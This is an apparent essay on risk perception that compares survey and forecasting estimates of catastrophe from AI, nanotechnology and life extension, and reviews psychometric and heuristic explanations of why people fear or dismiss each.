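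Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat these results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. They also expected answers to be distorted by the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. The estimates are also not quite consistent, because respondents gave all wars combined a 4% chance of ending humanity, which is less than they gave nanotechnology weapons alone. Both estimates could be right if terrorists used the weapons outside any war, but it seems more likely that people filled in each row without checking it against the others.

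The choice of respondents matters most. They had come to a conference whose programme listed molecular manufacturing and AI as its two existential risks, and those two came top in the survey. The survey is decent evidence of what people in that circle believed in 2008, but weak evidence of what chemists or computer scientists believed.

Life extension was not on the survey's list of dangers. Respondents could add their own, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not report life extension among the additions. Several respondents added a totalitarian world government, which is the outcome Caplan feared from rulers who never die. Others added asteroids, electromagnetic pulses and contamination brought back by space probes.

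### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a much more careful exercise. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions settled within a couple of years. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

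Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, argued, and revised their numbers. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Accuracy is hard to reward on questions about 2100, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which each person also predicts the other participants' forecasts and earns more for coming close.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. For a catastrophe from AI, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

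Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Which danger ranks higher therefore depends on whether the comparison is of catastrophe or extinction.

Their priorities did not exactly match either ranking. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. When they asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, superforecasters answering after the tournament put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded at the margin. The gap between probability and issue priority thus also appears among people who forecast as a hobby.

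Respondents in 2008 treated nanotechnology as a danger that rivaled AI, but in 2022 it had no question of its own. Teams instead discussed it as one of the methods an AI might use to kill people, along with bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. One team brought up grey goo, acknowledged that Drexler had walked back his concerns, and asked what would stop an artificial general intelligence (AGI) from building self-replicating nanobots anyway. Another team replied, in effect, that being able to design such machines doesn't mean being able to manufacture enough of them to kill a tenth of humanity.

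The gap between 0.38% and 3% reflects more than doubts that AGI will arrive, because most of the disagreement clearly remains when everybody assumes that it does. A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the economy as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it, though I wouldn't rely on the exact ratios because the two sets of questions defined extinction slightly differently.

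Much of the debate was about logistics. Sceptics pointed to the two million people who live in the Sahara and to isolated peoples who depend on nobody else, and asked why an AI would bother to hunt them down. Those who were more worried answered that an AI could kill such people unintentionally, for example by changing the climate or the atmosphere to suit its machines.

The tournament also included a question related to Caplan's fear, though it was not about life extension. Participants forecast the share of the world's population living under autocracy, which was then about 71%. Superforecasters expected it to be 65.5% by 2100, and experts expected 55%. The arguments Williams reported were about communications technology, AI, recent democratic reversals and birth rates in autocracies, not about rulers living longer.

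### Why so few minds changed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* lists among the main findings that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Months of paid argument did not bring the two groups closer together, although the organisers had expected this, or had at least designed the tournament to encourage it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the stalemate is easier to explain if people look for evidence that supports what they already think than if they weigh each new argument impartially. They suggest that people do this more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried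 everyone else was.

Participants who commented on the announcement had more mundane explanations. One said they usually waited more than a week for feedback, long enough to forget the details, and struggled with hastily written notes from teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The participants' complaints are plausible, so the tournament is not a clean test of whether argument can settle the matter.

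About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long treated AI as a leading danger, so how the experts were recruited may explain part of their pessimism. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that many people highly skilled in machine learning know little about the basic ideas of AI safety. That unfamiliarity might explain why some experts worry less. But people who find those ideas convincing are also the most likely to study them, so worry could as easily lead to familiarity as result from it.

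Reciprocal scoring doesn't settle who is right either. In both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar acknowledges that this could be a reason to trust the lower numbers, but adds that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

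### If a catastrophe happens, what will have caused it?

Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and build a reputation for accuracy. Since 2018, its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) has asked how likely AI, nanotechnology and other risks are to be the cause if a global catastrophe kills at least 10% of the human population this century. The psychologist David Mandel recorded the answers on 20 July 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (2023). Forecasters gave AI a 41% chance of being the cause, nuclear war 33%, biotechnology 27%, climate change or geoengineering 5%, and nanotechnology 3%. These add up to 109% because each figure comes from a separate question with its own group of forecasters, and nothing requires the total to be 100%.

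| Date of forecasts | AI | Nanotechnology | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 41% | 3% | 14 to 1 |
| October 2024 (AI), December 2024 (nanotechnology) | 30% | 3% | 10 to 1 |
| November 2025 | 28% | 2% | 14 to 1 |
| June 2026 (AI), November 2025 (nanotechnology) | 25% | 2% | 12 to 1 |

Forecasters disagree widely about AI. In August 2025, Metaculus displayed a range of 13% to 54% around its 28% estimate. Its range for nanotechnology in December 2024 was only 1% to 5%, so forecasters seem to share the view that the figure there is low.

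AI's share of the estimated risk of catastrophe has fallen since 2023, despite AI's rapid advances. The share could fall because other risks grew, even if the danger from AI stayed the same. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 4% and the chance of any catastrophe is 10%, so AI's share is 40%. If war and disease raise the total to 16%, AI's share drops to 25% even though the chance of an AI catastrophe is still 4%. The number of Metaculus users forecasting on AI also grew from 291 to 468 over the period, and the newcomers may have been less worried.

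On companion Metaculus questions about severity, forecasters gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, and a 48% chance that a nanotechnology catastrophe would. They think nanotechnology is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but if it did, they would expect a worse one than AI would cause. The science-fiction dismissal follows the same pattern. Multiplying the figures makes AI about eight times as likely as nanotechnology to cause a near-extinction, compared with twelve times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

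### From a tie to twelve to one

Nanotechnology was level with AI in the 2008 Oxford survey, and its share on Metaculus is now about a twelfth of AI's. The two ratios measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Some of the apparent decline is probably real, though, since AI has advanced quickly and nobody has built an assembler.

The tie was for extinction, whereas the Metaculus ratio is for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The closest 2008 match is the column for a billion deaths, roughly 15% of the world's population at the time, where the estimate for nanotechnology weapons was twice that for AI. Matching the thresholds therefore makes the apparent collapse larger.

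Metaculus asks about a nanotechnology "failure-mode", which sounds more like an accident than an attack. If forecasters read it that way, their estimates should be compared with the accident row, and the change since 2008 would be modest. The 2008 estimate for AI was already five times the one in that row for a billion deaths and ten times for extinction. A forecaster in 2026 also has to decide whether to count a catastrophe in which an AI builds the nanomachines under AI or nanotechnology, and after the discussions of 2022 it would be natural to choose AI.

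The respondents differ as well. One group attended a conference about catastrophes, and the other consists of volunteers on a website who can see the community's forecast. The Metaculus series at least repeats the same questions, and its ratio has moved between about ten and fourteen to one since 2023 with no clear direction. That movement may be mostly rounding, because a displayed 2% could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%.

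### Expert surveys of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It uses the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is rapid, so that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2%.

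The institute also calculated the share of total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median was about 67% with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so entangled with everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the remaining dangers substantial. The disagreement is partly about how to classify risks. If an AI system helps somebody start a nuclear war, one expert might count the deaths under AI and another under nuclear weapons, even if their forecasts of the war are the same.

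*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 24 AI risks using a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, the 272 participants judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business went on as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. This threshold was lower than that of the 2026 panel, whose experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 1% chance even with rapid progress. The risk categories also overlap, and the researchers warned against adding the probabilities together, according to MIT Sloan.

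Five of the risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed practical countermeasures. One was inequality and unemployment, and another was the centralisation of power. Both resemble harms that critics expect from life extension. Because the threshold for a catastrophe is set partly in money, an ordinary social problem can qualify as one. No comparable panel has rated longer lives on the same scale, so it is unknown whether specialists would class them the same way.

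### Do experts and the public agree about AI?

Mandel used the tournament and the Metaculus questions to argue that experts and the public both see AI as the greatest global danger. Such agreement would be unusual. The public has tended to see much more danger in nuclear power, for instance, than experts do. Mandel's paper was a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, and he wrote that the basis for the agreement was still unclear.

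Mandel's evidence about the public came from 912 college graduates, mostly in Britain and the United States, whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed alongside the tournament. Their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, close to the AI experts' 3% and identical to the figure for experts in other fields. But he gave no estimate from the public for any other danger, and two groups can agree about the size of one risk while ranking it differently among the rest. When the pollster YouGov asked Americans in 2023 to pick the most likely causes of extinction, 55% chose nuclear war and 17% chose AI, according to Rethink Priorities (2024).

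The 2% estimate changed greatly when the question was asked differently. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to fill in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The format and the examples changed together, so the result doesn't show which caused the drop. Either way, it is hard to say that these graduates held a settled belief for experts to agree with. A researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to the subject or to small probabilities. The tournament did not test this.

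Mandel's claim about the specialists is better supported, but only for extinction. Superforecasters and experts both rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity, although the expert figure compares AI specialists' estimates for AI with nuclear specialists' estimates for nuclear weapons. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

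The 2026 panel allows a more direct comparison between experts and the public, because everyone answered the same question. It asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and members of the public at 35%.

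## Psychological explanations of alarm and indifference

Most people can say whether AI seems dangerous, though few have tried to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Since the 1970s, psychologists have used two main approaches to study what such judgements depend on. Some ask people to describe many hazards and look for the qualities that the frightening ones share. Others look for heuristics, mental shortcuts that can make people misjudge how likely or how large a harm is. The first approach explains fairly well why longer lives might alarm people less than AI does. The main weakness of the second is that it can explain almost any reaction to any of the three technologies.

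### Dread and the unknown

Car crashes kill far more people every year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. In their 1978 paper *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues proposed that people respond to the qualities of a hazard as well as its death toll. Their method became known as the psychometric paradigm.

Participants first judge how risky each hazard on a list is. They then rate each hazard on qualities such as how new it is, how controllable, and how likely to kill. The researchers average the answers, reduce the qualities to a few underlying dimensions, and check how well those dimensions predict perceived risk. They can combine qualities because ratings of some are correlated. For instance, people tend to think that scientists understand new hazards poorly, so a single dimension can represent both how new a hazard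 is and how poorly scientists understand it.

Fischhoff's group found two dimensions in how people judge hazards. Hazards high on "dread" kill many people at once, are almost certain to be fatal when something goes wrong, and frighten people at a gut level. Hazards high on "the unknown" are new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored unusually high on both dimensions.

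Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with the same 30 activities and technologies. The original participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands, while the new ones, in August 2013, were 75 Americans from an online labour market. Thirty-three of them ranked the items by risk of death, gave the safest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. The other 42 did the same for benefits. All 75 then said whether each item needed to be safer and, if so, by how much, and rated it on nine seven-point scales.

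The order of the hazards by perceived risk had changed little in 35 years, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order). Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were rated among the riskiest, and food colouring was still near the bottom. Two dimensions again accounted for most of the variation in the nine qualities, at 84%. Dread had grown in importance and now included lack of control and lack of choice.

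The result for the unknown is harder to fit to the usual account, in which people fear what is new and poorly understood. Fox-Glassman and Weber arrived at this equation:

perceived risk = 35.3 − (4.48 × unknown) + (4.36 × dread)

A hazard that is average on both dimensions scores about 35. More dread raises the score, while being less well known lowers it. The choice of hazards probably explains part of this, since the best-known ones on the list include handguns and fire fighting, while the less familiar ones include food colouring and preservatives. But when the researchers entered the nine qualities separately, newer hazards came out as riskier, other things equal. So did hazards that people can control, which is the opposite of what most accounts of dread would suggest. None of these separate effects is very reliable, because the nine qualities overlap and there are only 30 hazards.

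In 1978, people wanted larger safety improvements for hazards they considered riskier, but by 2013 that relationship had nearly vanished. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, 77, yet participants on average considered the present level of risk about acceptable. Motor vehicles scored 50, and the people who had rated risks wanted them to be almost eight times safer.

### A thousand hazards

Thirty hazards are too few to test the method properly. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) presents the Basel Risk Norms, a set of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were, from −100 to 100. A separate sample of 2,360 people rated the items on nine qualities close to those of 1978. The average ratings of these qualities predicted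 81.8% of the variation in average perceived risk among items not used to fit the model.

Dread and the unknown did not separate cleanly. A single dimension explained most of the variation in ratings, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and being unknown to the people exposed, which should belong to the second dimension, were at least as closely tied to the first. Other researchers divide the qualities differently. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists the number of people exposed as a third dimension that studies have repeatedly found. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), which applied the method to diseases, found that lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension for half of the risks. "Dread and the unknown" is a convenient summary, but the number and make-up of the dimensions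 seem to depend on which hazards people rate.

Hussain and colleagues also tried to predict perceived risk without the nine qualities. They used data from a project in which more than 90,000 people gave the first words that came to mind when shown a cue word. These associations alone predicted 74.9% of the variation in perceived risk, and adding them to the nine qualities raised the total to 91.0%. They captured information that the nine qualities had missed, including feelings about a word and how common it is. When few people have encountered a technology, respondents may judge its risk mostly by such associations.

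### Averages and individuals

The method explains 81.8% of the differences between average ratings of hazards. These averages are much easier to predict than one person's rating of one hazard, because about 150 people rated the riskiness of each Basel item, and averaging over so many removes most of what is peculiar to each of them.

Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the average ratings of different hazards have a variance (a standard measure of spread) of 100, and individual ratings of any one hazard vary around its average with a variance of 300. Averaging over 150 people reduces the second variance to 300 ÷ 150 = 2, so almost all the remaining variation is between hazards. If the nine qualities explain 82% of the variance between hazards and none of the variance between people, they account for 82 ÷ (100 + 2), or about 80%, of the variance in the averages, but only 82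 ÷ (100 + 300), or about 20%, of the variance in individual ratings.

Researchers can ask why people in general fear nuclear power more than bicycles, or why one person fears nuclear power more than her neighbour does. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) reports a study in Santiago, Chile, that separated the effect of this choice of question from the effect of averaging people's ratings. The qualities explained less when the researchers used individual ratings instead of averages, and also when they tried to explain differences between participants rather than between hazards. The two reductions were about equally large.

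The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg was the most persistent critic of the psychometric paradigm. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argued that the model leaves most of the variance in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty carries little weight, and that researchers had measured dread badly. He thought that repeating a misleading method did nothing to validate it. He suggested that one missing factor was the belief that a technology tampers with nature. According to *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002), this belief strongly affects whether people accept the technology.

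His criticism is strongest against claims about individuals. The Basel result is hard to dismiss as an explanation of why an average person fears one hazard more than another, and the study's items were not limited to those that Slovic's group chose. Some later researchers have defended the method for individuals too. *Participant-focused analysis* reports that the classic model may account for differences among participants, and that their positions on its dimensions depend partly on their social background.

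People's opinions about AI vary widely. Knowledge doesn't seem to explain much of this variation, since Sjöberg found that it accounts for very little of the difference in perceived risk within the general population. People's social values may explain more. Researchers call this idea cultural cognition and have tested it with nanotechnology.

Sjöberg also reported that experts generally see risks much as the public does, but judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller. The heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement on extinction do not fit this pattern.

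### Placing the three technologies

The 1978 list of 30 hazards does not include AI, nanotechnology or any treatment for ageing. Hussain and colleagues include AI among their items but report no separate ratings for it, and they do not discuss nanotechnology or life extension. The table therefore starts with two hazards that have real ratings. The first two columns of figures are Fox-Glassman and Weber's averages, rounded to one decimal place. The last three are invented and only illustrate how a respondent might plausibly answer.

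| Quality (1 to 7) | Nuclear power (measured) | Prescription antibiotics (measured) | AI that escapes control (illustrative) | Grey goo (illustrative) | Drug that slows ageing (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.1 | 3.8 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.6 | 4.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.5 | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
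| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| New to old | 3.7 | 4.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kills one at a time to many at once | 6.0 | 2.4 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Calm to dread | 5.3 | 2.3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Not fatal to fatal | 5.7 | 3.3 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| **Perceived risk** | **64** | **20** | **Not measured** | **Not measured** | **Not measured** |

The ageing drug resembles antibiotics on most of the qualities associated with dread, and people rated antibiotics less than a third as risky as nuclear power. The resemblance is partly due to the scales' focus on death. Participants in the 1978 study, and in the 2013 study that repeated its instructions, were told to consider the risk of dying, and several of the scales concern when or how a hazard kills. Crowding, unequal access and permanent rulers are hardly "fatal", so a respondent could worry about all three and still rate the drug low on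 these scales. Adding a scale for tampering with nature, as Sjöberg's work suggests, would probably make the drug look more worrying.

Escaped AI and grey goo have nearly the same profile, and both are more extreme than nuclear power on several scales. The paradigm therefore predicts that people will find them about equally alarming. If people worry about one and dismiss the other as science fiction, the difference must come from something the scales leave out, most obviously probability. On every scale, people rate what a hazard is like, on the assumption that it exists. That is reasonable for bicycles and X-rays, but when nobody has built the machines, people disagree about how likely the hazard is, which the scales don't measure.

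The wording of the items matters too. The Basel items are single words or pairs of words, which the researchers acknowledge capture context poorly. One person might read "artificial intelligence" as a chess program and another as a machine that takes over the world. A respondent who takes "nanotechnology" to mean particles in a face cream is judging something more like food colouring (perceived risk 17) or pesticides (31) than grey goo. The ratings were also complete by 10 October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so they record what people thought of AI before most of them had used a chatbot.

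Taken literally, the equation from 2013 implies that people become more alarmed as they get to know a dreaded technology, which is a further reason for caution. For example, if AI scored 4 on dread and 3 on the unknown (both invented scores), its perceived risk would be 35.3 − 13.4 + 17.4, or about 39. If people became familiar with AI but dreaded it just as much, so that its score for the unknown fell to −1, its perceived risk would rise to about 57. The equation comes from 30 hazards that already existed, and nobody has shown that it holds for life extension, nanotechnology or AI.

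### Examples that come to mind

People often judge probability using mental shortcuts called heuristics. Yudkowsky reviewed these in his chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he argued that the errors psychologists find in the laboratory could also distort judgements about human extinction.

The availability heuristic, which Sandberg and Bostrom thought might have distorted their survey, is judging how likely or common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether certain letters, such as K, appear more often at the start of English words or in third position. Most chose the start, because words that begin with K are easier to think of, although K is more common in third position. Slovic's group later found that people thought accidents, which make the news, killed about as many Americans as disease did,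 when disease killed roughly sixteen times as many.

People can also imagine examples. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students given symptoms that were easy to picture thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who struggled to picture vague symptoms rated their chances lower than people who had not tried to imagine the disease.

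Availability predicts alarm about AI. Films have shown murderous machines for decades, and since July 2026 people have also had a real attack by AI agents to remember. Grey goo was easy to imagine when *Prey* and the British headlines were recent, and became harder to imagine as time passed. Life extension readily brings to mind old rulers and strained pension systems but not a catastrophe, which would explain why people treat its harms as ordinary.

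But availability can just as easily explain complacency. Somebody who uses a chatbot every day has hundreds of examples of AI doing nothing terrible. Yudkowsky himself expected this effect, since nobody can remember a human extinction. He cited research suggesting that people who had lived through small floods treated them as the worst that could happen.

Even specialists can find it hard to apply the idea consistently. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggested that an airliner crash in San Francisco in July 2013 had helped to make general aviation seem more catastrophic than it did in 1978. Yet the crash involved a commercial flight, and commercial aviation had become less dreaded, which they linked to its improving safety record. They called such explanations speculation. To test one, a researcher would first have to measure which examples people think of, and then ask how worried they are.

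### Liking and fearing

The affect heuristic is using a general good or bad feeling about something to answer specific questions about it. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested it in 2000 by giving people information about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read only that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks. Information about risks shifted perceived benefits in the opposite direction. In reality, a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous.

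If people judge a technology's dangers by how they feel about it, those who find AI useful should rate it as safer, and those who resent it for threatening their jobs should also think it more likely to run out of control. Life extension could seem safe or dangerous, depending on whether a respondent pictures another fifty healthy years or another fifty years in a nursing home. The word "nanotechnology" probably evokes little feeling in most people, so their feelings may depend on whether they first hear it compared to computer chips or to asbestos.

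This predicts that perceived risk should fall as perceived benefit rises. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relationship across their 30 hazards, and neither did the original study. But in 2013 one group of people rated the risks and another rated the benefits, so no individual's feelings could have influenced both ratings. The relationship could still exist within individuals even though it didn't appear in the averages.

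Dread may also depend less on emotion than the word suggests. In *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) gave 1,838 people from 28 countries emotional or neutral versions of the same questions. The emotional wording mostly affected ratings of personal control and choice. It did not change judgements of how severe the consequences would be, which accounted for most of dread. If that holds for future technologies, frightening language about AI would make people feel more helpless without making them think extinction any worse.

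The affect heuristic does not easily explain how transhumanists judged nanotechnology and AI. They were more enthusiastic about both than almost anyone, so by the heuristic they should have seen little danger, yet they wrote many of the early warnings. The heuristic fits their attitude to life extension much better.

### Large numbers

Scope neglect is the failure to care about a problem in proportion to its size. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to prevent birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman's explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and pay according to how the picture makes them feel.

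Critics of the bird study point out that participants also read that the three numbers amounted to much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2% of the bird population, which all sound like small losses. But Yudkowsky cited other evidence, including a survey about drinking water in which multiplying the number of deaths by about 600 only quadrupled what people would pay to prevent them.

Scope neglect predicts that people will worry too little about extinction, whether from AI or nanomachines, relative to smaller disasters. Stefan Schubert and colleagues have since tested how people judge extinction. With life extension, the large number of deaths is an argument for the technology rather than against it. Advocates cite Bostrom's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, most of them from ageing, and are puzzled that it moves so few people. Scope neglect may explain this too, because 150,000 deaths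 may feel much like 150.

Scope neglect also makes people too concerned about small harms. If one fatal accident with a self-driving car upsets people almost as much as a thousand would, they will seem alarmed about AI when the death toll is low and indifferent when it is high. Because scope neglect affects every large danger in the same way, it can't explain why people would worry about extinction from AI but not from grey goo.

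Yudkowsky also thought that very large disasters put people into a separate mode of thinking. He wrote that people who would never dream of hurting a child may respond to talk of extinction by wondering whether humanity deserves to survive. He had no experiment to support this, but anyone who has discussed the subject socially will probably recognise the reaction.

### Detailed stories

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described an outspoken woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and it occurs because an added detail often makes a claim more believable even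 though it cannot make the claim more probable.

Professionals make the mistake too. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities. But the fallacy becomes much less common when people think in frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda would be bank tellers. Part of the problem may therefore lie in how people interpret the question.

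A detailed story should therefore frighten people more than a bare claim. "AI designs a nanomachine that kills everyone" should seem more likely than "AI kills everyone", although it cannot be, because it is only one of the ways AI could kill everyone. *Prey* should have made people more afraid of nanotechnology than a technical paper could, and Caplan's description of a Stalin whom doctors keep in perfect health should be more persuasive than a general remark about tyranny. By the same reasoning, the one-sentence statement of 2023 should have seemed less plausible to readers than a detailed scenario.

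Both sides can use this against each other. Sceptics say that an AI catastrophe requires a long series of events, any of which might not happen, and that people overlook this when the story is good. If seven steps are independent and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them happen is only 48%, and people usually guess too high. The alarmed reply that things could go wrong in many separate ways. If there are seven independent ways, each with a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one happens is 52%, and people usually guess too low. Whether a danger is more like the seven steps or the seven ways depends on facts about the technology, so it can't be decided from psychology.

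### Claims that sound absurd

In a 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky suggested that people treat whatever sounds absurd as impossible, and he connected this to availability. If nothing like an event has ever happened, no example comes to mind, so the event seems impossible. He noted that many past developments would have sounded ridiculous a century earlier. This is the least well tested of the five ideas, because his case rests mostly on such examples and on research about floods, not on experiments with claims that sound absurd.

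The tendency to dismiss whatever sounds absurd would explain why people write off some dangers as science fiction. Grey goo sounds ridiculous, and unlike AI, it has had no working product to make it sound less so. Thinking machines sounded just as ridiculous to many people until they could talk to one. Life extension is harder to explain this way. Living to 150 also sounds absurd, yet Kass and Fukuyama took the possibility seriously enough to argue about pensions and promotion. People may be reacting to the harm rather than the technology, and an old man refusing to retire doesn't sound absurd. But one could equally say that people don't worry about immortal dictators because immortality sounds absurd, and then the same heuristic would explain both the worry and its absence.

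Rejecting absurd claims is also often right. Most people who dismiss a perpetual-motion machine could not explain the physics, but they are still correct. Those who laughed at the idea of grey goo in 2003 have so far come to no harm from doing so. A mental shortcut is a bias only when it leads people to a wrong conclusion, and nobody can show that it has without first establishing how large the danger is.

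Yudkowsky ended his chapter by warning that people who know a little psychology are tempted to join arguments about technology they don't understand by diagnosing the other side. He thought any uncomfortable idea would then look like the product of some bias. He advised starting with the factual errors in an argument and, if it contains none, not discussing the psychology of the person making it.

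## Surveys on life extension and nanotechnology

Psychologists' work on dread suggests that people should find longer lives less alarming than runaway machines, but polls only partly support this. In 2004 four in five Americans said they were not worried about nanotechnology, while in 2013 about half thought radical life extension would be bad for society. But the harms people expected from longer lives were ordinary ones, such as crowding and unfair access.

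Very few respondents in these polls reported fearing a catastrophe. The rest may have thought about the possibility and judged it unlikely, or the interviewer may never have raised it. We need to know which dangers the researchers mentioned and how much respondents already knew to tell which explanation is right.

### Americans on living to 120

Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) reports a telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,012 American adults, conducted between 21 March and 8 April 2013, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Interviewers asked them to suppose that new medical treatments slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. 56% said they would not want the treatments themselves and 38% said they would, but 68% expected most people to want them. 51% said the treatments would be bad for society and 41% said they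 would be good for it.

Personal reluctance and fear for society overlap, but not completely. According to Pew Research Center, 83% of those who thought the treatments would be bad for society would refuse them, which is about 42% of the whole sample (83% of 51%). Since 56% would refuse in all, about 14% would refuse without calling the treatments bad for society, so roughly a quarter of those who would refuse must have some other reason. About 9% of the sample would want the treatments but did not call them good for society.

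The other three quarters of the refusals are harder to interpret. Some people may have turned the treatments down because they feared the effects on society. Others may have disliked the thought of living to 120 and then judged it bad for society too, as the affect heuristic would lead us to expect.

The survey's designers deliberately did not specify how healthy people would be at 120, so many respondents may have pictured a long and miserable old age. The median ideal lifespan respondents gave was 90 years, about 11 more than American life expectancy at the time, and only 9% wanted to live past 100.

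Interviewers then read out a series of statements about the treatments.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone should be able to get the treatments if they want them | 79% | 19% |
| Only wealthy people would have access | 66% | 33% |
| Scientists would offer the treatments before fully understanding the effects on health | 66% | 32% |
| Longer lives would strain natural resources | 66% | 31% |
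| The treatments would be fundamentally unnatural | 58% | 37% |
| The economy would be more productive because people could work longer | 44% | 53% |

Survey respondents worried that life extension would lead to crowding and inequality, as commentators do. They also worried that the treatments would be untested, a concern commentators raise less often. Most respondents called the treatments unnatural, which fits Sjöberg's view that people resist technologies that seem to tamper with nature.

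These figures show how many people expected each harm, not how bad they expected it to be. Someone who thinks longer lives would push up the price of water gives the same answer as someone who expects famine. Some of the agreement may not be about life extension, because in the same survey 61% said world population growth would be a major problem anyway. People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them.

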